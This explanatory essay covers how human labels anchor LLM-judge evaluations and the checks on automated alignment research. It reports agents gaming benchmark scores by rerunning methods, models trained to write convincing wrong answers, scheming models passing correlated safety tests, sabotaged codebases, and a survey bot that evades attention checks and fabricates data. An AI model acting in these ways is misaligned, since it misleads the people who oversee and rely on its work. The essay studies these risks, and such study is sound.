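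Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an AI judge grades 100 of the answers wrongly. The most useful judge with that error rate flags all 100 failures along with 100 correct answers. People still have to find out how many of the flagged answers are wrong, but each of their labels is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and wrongly flags 50 correct answers, each human label is worth 1.25. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts add nothing to the human labels.

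The theorem assumes that scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased. It also assumes that the method can use the judge's verdicts but not the content of individual prompts. Comparing a with b makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference.

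The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is 2/ε, so a judge with a fifth as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to ten. A judge might be much more accurate than the model when a strong model judges a weak one, when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge, or when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the worked example, the judge disagreed with people on 15% of outputs and people marked 38% as failures, so the limit was about five. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the actual gain was less than two.

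Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on real data, namely exam questions from MMLU and chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two. Those models are now old, but the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so better judges relax the limit only if they improve faster than the models they judge.

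Safety tests can easily meet the condition by accident. If a model behaves safely in 99% of cases, any judge that is wrong at least 1% of the time is no more accurate than the model, and the factor of two applies. Such a judge might still be very useful for finding examples of unsafe behaviour, but it can't replace many of the human labels needed to measure how common that behaviour is.

### Why more judges add so little

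An obvious way to get a better judge is to average several. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The error in their average then has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited judges |
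|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A panel of AI judges with correlation r between them is never worth more than 1/r independent judges. At a correlation of 0.6, which Shi and colleagues measured between Sonnet and Gemini, 32 judges are worth about 1.6 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models did tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent after accounting for each item's difficulty, their majority vote would have been right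 about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Combining models from different companies barely helped, because their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same items. That comparison probably favors people, because it treated the majority human answer as correct, so a model that was right when most people were wrong counted as mistaken.

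### How many people are 32 judges worth?

The formula counts independent judges, which are not the same as people. Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with people directly in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They gave 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a good panel should split in about the same proportions. They measured the squared distance between the panel's split and the human split, then asked how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

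On the first dataset, one person's label has an average squared distance of about 0.454 from the human split, and averaging m people's labels reduces this to 0.454/m. The panel's squared distance was 0.197, so it was as accurate as 0.454 / 0.197 ≈ 2.3 people. On the other two datasets, it was as accurate as 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding more models like these 32 would hardly help, because the three figures could never exceed about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In a separate test on toxic comments, a different panel of 32 was only as accurate as 1.5 people.

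Other ways of counting give different results. When Li and colleagues scored each model as right or wrong, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. When they estimated how many people would show the same variety of errors, the result was between four and six and a half. The first count is the relevant one for learning how people would answer, because a panel can be varied and still be far from what people think.

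Even that count is not a rate at which models can replace people. On the first dataset, 11% of the panel's squared error came from a constant bias towards some labels, which averaging over more items would not remove. Labels from randomly chosen people don't have this bias. The bias was negligible on the third dataset, but researchers needed the human labels to find that out.

Choosing the panel's members carefully did more than enlarging it. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy but made different mistakes. The new panels were slightly more accurate and came closer to the human split, by an amount equivalent to 11–33% more people. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same items, which probably exaggerates the gains, and choosing the panels required human labels.

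Cleverer ways of combining the votes recover little of the missing information. The reliable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with weights set using the answer key. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that if a judge prefers longer answers, its comparisons alone can't show whether those answers are better or the judge merely favours length. Researchers can separate the two with a few trusted labels, or by designing the comparison so that presentation varies independently of quality, but the second method works only for a bias they already suspect.

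### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human reviews a study would need without AI, n*. If a judge labels N outputs, Kim's variance formula implies that people must review about

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

of them. Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI labels it needs 65, and with 400 it needs 92. It can never need fewer than n*(1 − ρ²) = 60. If the judge is poor, more AI labels are nearly useless. For a study that would need 100 human reviews, doubling the AI labels from 200 to 400 cuts the requirement from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when it is 0.8.

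Researchers don't know ρ² before they have any human labels, so they have to estimate it from a pilot or an earlier study. If their estimate is too high, the study will be too small. In the first example, assuming 0.7 when the true value is 0.5 would lead them to collect 65 labels when they need about 105. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

People can also review a larger share of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human labels well for half of 1,000 outputs (ρ² = 0.8) and badly for the other half (ρ² = 0.3). The smallest sufficient sample has 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if reviewers sampled both halves equally. The largest reduction Kim found was about 13%, so a simple random sample is often good enough.

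Very small samples cause further problems, because researchers also have to estimate the judge's bias and the best weight from them. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in an experiment and treats 15 as the minimum. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for small samples in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good outputs, and keep both rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

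None of these sample sizes is enough for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 200 will usually contain no example of it. The judge and the reviewers may then agree on all 200, and the formula will give a correction of zero with almost no uncertainty, even though finding no missed failures in 200 outputs is compatible with missed failures in up to about 1.5% of all outputs. Reviewers can count the judge's false alarms by checking every output it flags, but estimating how many failures it misses still takes a large sample of the outputs it passed.

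### What breaks the correction

The human labels have to come from a random sample. Reviewers tend to prefer cases that are difficult for the judge, where its bias may differ from its overall bias. If the judge's pass rate on difficult outputs in the worked example were 20 points too high, a correction based only on those outputs would give 52% instead of 63%. Researchers can sample some outputs more heavily than others if they set each output's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly. An output with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be selected. Weighting can't reliably correct a sample in which raters skipped the outputs they found confusing.

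Researchers can also spoil a random sample after collecting it. If they read the disagreements and then adjust the judge's prompt, the judge will probably do better on those 200 outputs than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like this to p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). Researchers should tune the judge on labels that aren't part of the random sample.

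A correction also applies only to the model whose outputs people labelled. Like the error rates of human raters, a judge's bias can change when further training changes the outputs. Dorner and colleagues warn that this bias can vary greatly between models, so developers have to estimate it again for each one. At 200 labels per model, evaluating 20 versions takes 4,000 labels. When researchers change the judge instead, they can reuse existing labels by running the new judge on the same outputs.

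The human labels may themselves be biased. The method estimates how the same people would have labeled all 10,000 outputs. If they approve plausible wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, the 63% measures approval rather than correctness, and more labels only make that measurement more precise. Errors that the judge shares with people can even raise ρ, which may make the method look more efficient. Kim acknowledges that the sample-size formula does not account for unreliable raters.

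Researchers can correct the crowd's labels in the same way when better labels exist. Experts with plenty of time label a random part of the crowd's sample, and researchers use the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the crowd's average. Dorner and colleagues point out that the factor-of-two theorem also applies here. If the crowd is no more accurate than the model it rates, adding the crowd's labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

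## How do human data anchor research done by AI agents?

Developers can measure how one model behaves by correcting an LLM judge with a sample of human labels. Automated alignment researchers also choose the methods, run the experiments and report the results, so developers need data that the agents did not produce to check those results. Human data can provide a target metric that the agents try to raise, a held-out test that they never see, or a baseline that shows how well people do on the same problem.

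An agent working to raise a score may do so without fixing the underlying problem. A held-out test can reveal this, but it becomes less independent each time someone uses it to choose between methods. A human baseline is informative only if the people who set it had a fair chance to do well.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

All three roles appear in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known faults of language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an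 hour on one chip and received a score. Agents could read what the others had tried, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

The target for each fault was a set of three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, one untrained model scored 0.577 on a test of whether its answers stick to a source. Raising that to 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423 ≈ 29% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Requiring improvement on every benchmark mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

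Each fault had another benchmark held out for testing, stored under a user account that the agents could not read. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the held-out benchmark used a new setting where the model uses tools. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

The researchers then used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so those scores were no longer an independent check on that method. For an independent check, they used Petri, an auditing tool they had not used to select anything. In Petri, one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a model grades the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

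### Who or what decides the scores?

Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, and not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. How objective the benchmarks are depends on how they are scored:

| Measure | Role in the study | How an answer is scored |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) | Check on general ability | Against an answer key |
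| IFEval (following instructions) | Check on general ability | By a program |
| MASK | Target for deception | Against what the model says it believes when it is not under pressure |
| RAGTruth | Target for unsupported claims | By a model fine-tuned to detect them |
| Petri | Final test | By Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also plays the auditor |

People had decided what each benchmark should count as a fault, and the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before including a benchmark. That is enough to catch a badly broken scorer but not to establish that a scorer is accurate, because one that is wrong 11% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 25 responses right in a row.

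Leaving people out does no harm where a program can check the answer, but it is riskier when a model has to judge whether a reply was manipulative or too deferential. Anthropic's models acted as researcher, code monitor, auditor and judge, so a blind spot they share could go unnoticed at every stage. Using another company's model as the judge might not help much, since Kohli found that models from different companies make almost as many of the same mistakes as models from the same company do. If people graded a random sample of the audit conversations, the researchers could measure the judge's bias and correct for it.

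This matters more in the study's final experiment, where an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to score well on an audit. The early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by the agent, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected methods that made the model better at noticing tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which ruled out two ways of raising the score without improving the model. But both percentages come from the kind of audit that the agent was optimising for, so they are weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results. People who used the two models might notice a larger difference between them, or no difference at all.

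A human test could also supplement the check on general ability. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because, with samples of this size, the check only detects drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Users might well notice a smaller drop, and only asking them would show whether they prefer the untrained model. About 200 blind comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference for it, and the agents could not have tuned their methods to answers users had not yet given.

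### A baseline of 28 researchers

For the human baseline, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

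The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. On three of the faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

The agents could see their scores and try again, but the researchers could not. This was a large handicap for the researchers because a single failed benchmark gave a score of zero, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' advantage there may have come from refining the idea rather than having a better one.

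Luck also inflated the agents' results, because the result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If a method's score varies with a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. Some agents exploited this deliberately. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A held-out test exposes such luck, because a lucky score on one benchmark is unlikely to recur on another.

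Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that agents don't need people to propose methods when the benchmarks are already in place. However, all the runs began with a review of published research, so the agents always had human ideas to draw on.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides a fairer baseline for a narrower skill, designing informative experiments and interpreting them. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model decides which experiments to run, a fixed coding agent carries them out, and the score depends on how well the resulting solution works. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less compute for experiments,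 at about a thirtieth of the cost. The interval around the 2.3 estimate runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. The two skills may develop at different rates. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

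### Judging 92 pairs of research proposals

No benchmark score can determine in advance whether a proposed safety project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used experienced researchers' opinions as the standard. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in response to a final set of 45 questions.

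Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then selected pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

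The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. They put the figure for human researchers at 77%, based on scores from people who had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. For many pairs, no such person had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

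The 77% human agreement figure depends heavily on which pairs of proposals it includes. Researchers working alone agreed on only 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise the overall rate, which was 49% afterwards. Only the strongly confident judgments made after discussion clearly beat chance, at 68%, and requiring a larger gap in scores raised agreement further. The 77% therefore comes from cases in which a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure about it. On an ordinary pair, a model that guessed would agree with a researcher about as often as another researcher does.

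Even on the selected pairs, a model could score above 77%. If the labeller and the outside researchers are equally reliable, a model that always predicted the majority view would match about 87% of the labels.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and running the experiment could in principle show who was right. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No experiment would settle these disagreements, and a single label does not show them.

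The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected to this and noted that the researchers could confer while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

### What so small a set can resolve

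A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 / 92) ≈ 5.2 points. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation only if a single model scores below about 40% or above about 60%, and Fable 5 is right at the upper limit.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60% (50 + 1.84 × 5.2), so the top score alone is hardly evidence that any model has learned to judge research. The better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improved its results in a second format, where it scored one proposal at a time. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

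That leaves roughly 4 correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions had told them not to. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The explanation is plausible, but 17 points is only about three pairs.

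The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people is better supported, with a standard error of about 7 if the pairs are independent. They are not quite independent, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals and some appear ten times. If this halves the effective number of pairs, the standard error rises to nearly 10 and the gap is no longer clearly significant.

General capability does not seem to help much. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which is compatible with guessing. A model that reliably scored below chance would be detecting a real feature of the proposals but misinterpreting it, as Fable 5 may have done on the 18 pairs. With 92 pairs, though, small differences between models mean very little.

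Distinguishing two models five points apart would take far more data. If the models gave different answers on 30% of the pairs, researchers would need about 940 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time (45 questions, four people, half an hour each), or roughly one hour per usable pair. At that rate and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, 940 pairs would cost about $140,000. This is a lot for a benchmark but very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

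### Errors where reviewers are least likely to look

TASTE measures one judgment in a long chain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers what happens when agents do most of the work and people must use all of it to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. That work would lead to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Once deployed, the model helps assess its successor, so a mistake in one assessment can carry over to the next.

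Bowkis and colleagues expect even honest agents to make undetected errors on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Human research contains such errors too, but there are reasons to expect the agents' errors to be harder to find.

Training is the main reason that reviewers may miss errors in agents' work. If developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and keeps the ones they miss. Wen and colleagues observed the same process in small models that learned to write convincing wrong answers. Agents also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer who is used to human work may not think to check for that. Reviewers will also have more to read and less time for each result, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for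 them to follow.

Other sciences have survived poor judgment because later experiments corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity made them give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error if they discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

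Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model passes ten tests. A model that isn't scheming would pass every time, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with a probability of 1/1,024, so someone who began at 50% should now put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption and that any model would pass them. The probability that a schemer passes is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.101, and the chance of scheming is

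0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

That is about 90 times higher, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, as are the people who review them. Bowkis and colleagues note that connections between papers can be hard to detect, because a group of papers may depend on one another even when no two appear related. Better evidence would have to come from a test that doesn't rely on the shared assumption, and an experiment on people can sometimes be that test. If ten papers assume that human overseers will notice a certain kind of deception, a study of whether overseers do notice it could provide more evidence than an eleventh paper that makes the same assumption.

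### Tasks with known answers

To find out how well agents or reviewers handle such tasks, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources.

Sandwiching uses work that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. Researchers can compare the two groups' judgments to measure how often non-experts accept an agent's work when it is wrong. This requires the experts to be right, and the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam show that this can't be taken for granted. The design also can't test how experts would cope with work beyond their own understanding.

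The other source is research completed after a model's training data ends. Evaluators could give an agent the notes, code and early results of a finished project, have it try to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. Those findings don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's work. However, each new model is trained on more of the literature, so evaluators need to keep finding newer projects.

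Researchers also have to make sure that a model hasn't seen the paper. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* suggests giving the model only the title and the authors' names and asking for every detail it can recall. Researchers can give the same prompt to a model trained before the paper appeared, to see how much could be guessed from the title.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and measured how closely the proposals matched what the same fields published in 2026. The models' broad directions resembled those of human researchers, but their concrete approaches were far less similar. The comparison tests whether models anticipate what researchers will do, which is only loosely related to whether they have good ideas. A model that proposed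 an excellent experiment nobody had thought of would score poorly on it. For Bowkis and colleagues' purpose, the results of experiments are a better standard than later publications, because many researchers can choose the same unproductive direction.

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team get an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, describes a similar test with 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best LLM auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people with help from an LLM did slightly worse. Eleven codebases are too few for a precise comparison, but the result gives little reason to expect that a human reviewer with an AI assistant will catch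 most problems.

### When the anchor is itself approval

One objection to anchoring research in human judgment is that if people approve of wrong answers on the tasks that matter, a benchmark built from their approval will reward agents for the same mistakes. The expert labels will also make the benchmark look authoritative. A model could reach 77% on TASTE by learning what safety researchers find appealing in a ten-minute reading. If those researchers systematically overrate a fashionable technique, the model will overrate it too.

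The objection is correct about TASTE, and more labels would not answer it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the peer reviewers' scores for soundness. It is twelve times as large as TASTE and can distinguish models that TASTE can't. Ho and colleagues also checked the proposals against the original papers, but the benchmark still mostly measures reviewers' opinions.

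A low score on an approval benchmark is informative even if a high one isn't, because a model that can't predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer is not ready to replace their feedback. These benchmarks are safest as held-out tests. According to the reply on LessWrong, laboratories will try different ways of training a model and keep those that do well on the benchmark. With only 92 pairs, if a laboratory tried 20 useless changes on a model that guesses at random, the best one would appear to raise its score by about 10 percentage points by chance.

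Some anchors avoid the problem because their scores don't depend on anyone's approval. TasteVal scores the researcher's final solution, and a study that plants errors counts how many of those errors people find. Later results can also show that a confident reviewer was wrong. Records of people's preferences avoid the problem too, as long as the question is what people prefer.

These anchors are also limited to cases where someone can know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether skill on such cases carries over to tasks that people can't evaluate. An agent might find every planted bug and still misjudge what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing cases that resemble the real task, but deciding how closely they resemble it also takes judgment.

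Researchers can also use anchors with known answers to measure how strongly a reviewer's approval indicates that a paper is sound. Suppose some of the agent's papers contain planted flaws, and reviewers approve 80% of the sound papers and 60% of the flawed ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by only 0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.3. If reviewers approved 10% of the flawed papers instead, it would multiply the odds by 8. Without the planted papers, researchers couldn't tell these two cases apart. Some of the flaws should come from agents trained on reviewers' approval, because errors that people invent are probably easier for other people to find.

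## Should the data be collected now or left to AI researchers?

Planting flaws in papers and paying people to look for them is slow and expensive. If AI agents will soon run experiments on people better and more cheaply than human researchers can, it may make sense to wait for them. Whether it does depends on which parts of a study the agents speed up, and on whether data from 2026 will still be useful by then.

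### What agents can already take over

Agents can already run simple online experiments from beginning to end. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an AI system devised a psychology experiment, ran it with 288 participants, analysed the results and wrote the paper in about 17 hours, not counting the time spent collecting answers. It did this in three separate studies. The agents in *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), a Stanford project, also develop theories. They write a theory as a computer program, criticise it, design an experiment to test it, and launch the experiment on a crowdsourcing site. They were tested on the question of which sequences of coin flips look more random to people. In three independent runs, they found theories that fitted the data better than theories from the scientific literature.

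In both projects, agents replaced the researchers, but the participants were still people rather than simulations that may answer wrongly. Relying on human participants limits how much time the agents can save. Suppose a study takes 40 days of design and analysis and 20 days of ethics review, recruitment and data collection. If AI makes design and analysis 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 days to 20.4. Speeding up design and analysis alone can't make the study more than three times as fast.

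Surveying hundreds of people online at the same time can save some of those days, but it can't shorten the wait when a study has to follow people over time. Park and colleagues had to wait two weeks to find out how often people repeat their own answers, and a study of whether people grow more dependent on an assistant over six months has to run for the full six months.

### The case for collecting now

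Research agents work much faster than most human studies. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner set to work on alignment failures had at most 48 hours per run, so seven consecutive runs would fit into a two-week human study. If human data are to influence what the agents aim for, researchers need most of the data before the agents start. Otherwise the agents will optimise whatever scores exist, or developers will have to rely on the agents' judgment about what is worth pursuing.

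The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), lists scarce data among the reasons AI systems might fail to do good alignment research even if they are capable of it and aren't scheming. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. He thinks this makes data scarcity a more pressing problem for alignment than for other kinds of safety work, and he offers no clever solution. Carlsmith mainly discusses data for training AI researchers and getting good work out of them, but the same few experts would also have to supply the reference labels for checking that work.

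Early data are also more useful because errors can carry over from one safety assessment to the next, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns. If an early study finds that reviewers approve too many flawed papers, developers can change the review process before they rely on it. A year later, they would have to reconsider every paper the reviewers had approved in the meantime.

Preparing a study can be as useful as running it. An earlier proposal, *High-quality human data*, called for an organisation that would put quality ahead of cost and build capacity for "crunch time", when safety teams might suddenly need a moderately large amount of human data. Such an organisation could recruit experts, test the instructions and get ethical approval for a general protocol long before anyone knew which model would need testing. Collecting the answers might then take days instead of months.

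### The case for waiting

Carlsmith also acknowledges that people trying to use AI for safety work may start too early and waste time on something that would have been far more efficient after one more improvement in AI. The same could be true of human studies. Suppose a study costs $100,000, with $30,000 going to participants and $70,000 to researchers' time. If AI agents cut the cost of researchers' time by 90%, the study would cost $37,000, and a team that waited could run almost three studies for the original price.

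Agents may also think of better experiments. Carlsmith expects automated researchers to test many methods of oversight, including some that nobody has thought of yet. For example, they could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice more. Judgments collected now can only cover methods that already exist.

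These are good reasons to postpone a large study of one particular method, but weaker reasons to postpone small studies, since agents will need earlier results to learn from and to check their own work against. The main disagreement is about how much time will pass between the arrival of agents that are good at human studies and the decisions that depend on the results. If it is two years, waiting does little harm, but if it is a month, any study that takes longer will come too late. Nobody can be confident about that interval. Collecting too late is the worse mistake, because it could leave developers without evidence when they decide whether to trust a model, while collecting too early wastes some money.

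### How quickly do human data go out of date?

A rating of a chatbot's reply remains an accurate record of what somebody thought of that reply, but developers usually want to know about their current model. Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Before they finished the analysis, every major AI company had released new models. Xu and Malkin argue that their findings about how people use the models will last longer than their findings about the models themselves.

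Findings about human psychology can last for decades. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes an automated online trial with 1,193 participants that replicated eight classic findings. Classic findings are more likely than most to replicate, because psychologists tend to forget the ones that fail. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that the systematic errors AISI wants to map, such as those caused by limited attention or moral blind spots, will outlast any particular AI model.

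People may go on trusting confident writing for generations, but how often it misleads them can change when a model is trained further, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A measured error rate can therefore become outdated, though developers can still reuse the protocol, meaning the instructions, the questions with known answers and the scoring rule.

AI can also change people's behaviour even when they aren't using it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) calls this "spillover". For example, someone who suspects that their partner in an economic game is a chatbot may cooperate less. The paper also cites evidence that spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT, and that brief use of a language model can make people's later unaided work worse. If such effects are common, a 2026 measurement of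 how well people check AI work without help may be a poor guide to how well they will do it in 2028.

Attitudes to AI probably change faster still. Rilla and colleagues suggest that as AI becomes a normal part of life, people may come to accept using it even where it is discouraged. An old survey then no longer shows current opinion, but it is the only way to measure how opinion has changed. Researchers who first ask a question in 2028 cannot find out how people would have answered it in 2026. This argument for collecting data now depends less on forecasts about AI research than any of the others.

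### Are the answers still human?

Another risk of waiting is that genuine human answers will become harder to get. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that the workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries. Using a model was especially tempting for this task, because models can easily do the laborious work of summarising.

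Two years later, the concern had moved from help with writing to agents that take the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent with an invented identity and a memory of its earlier answers. It imitated human reading times and made plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading the questions. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and produce data supporting it.

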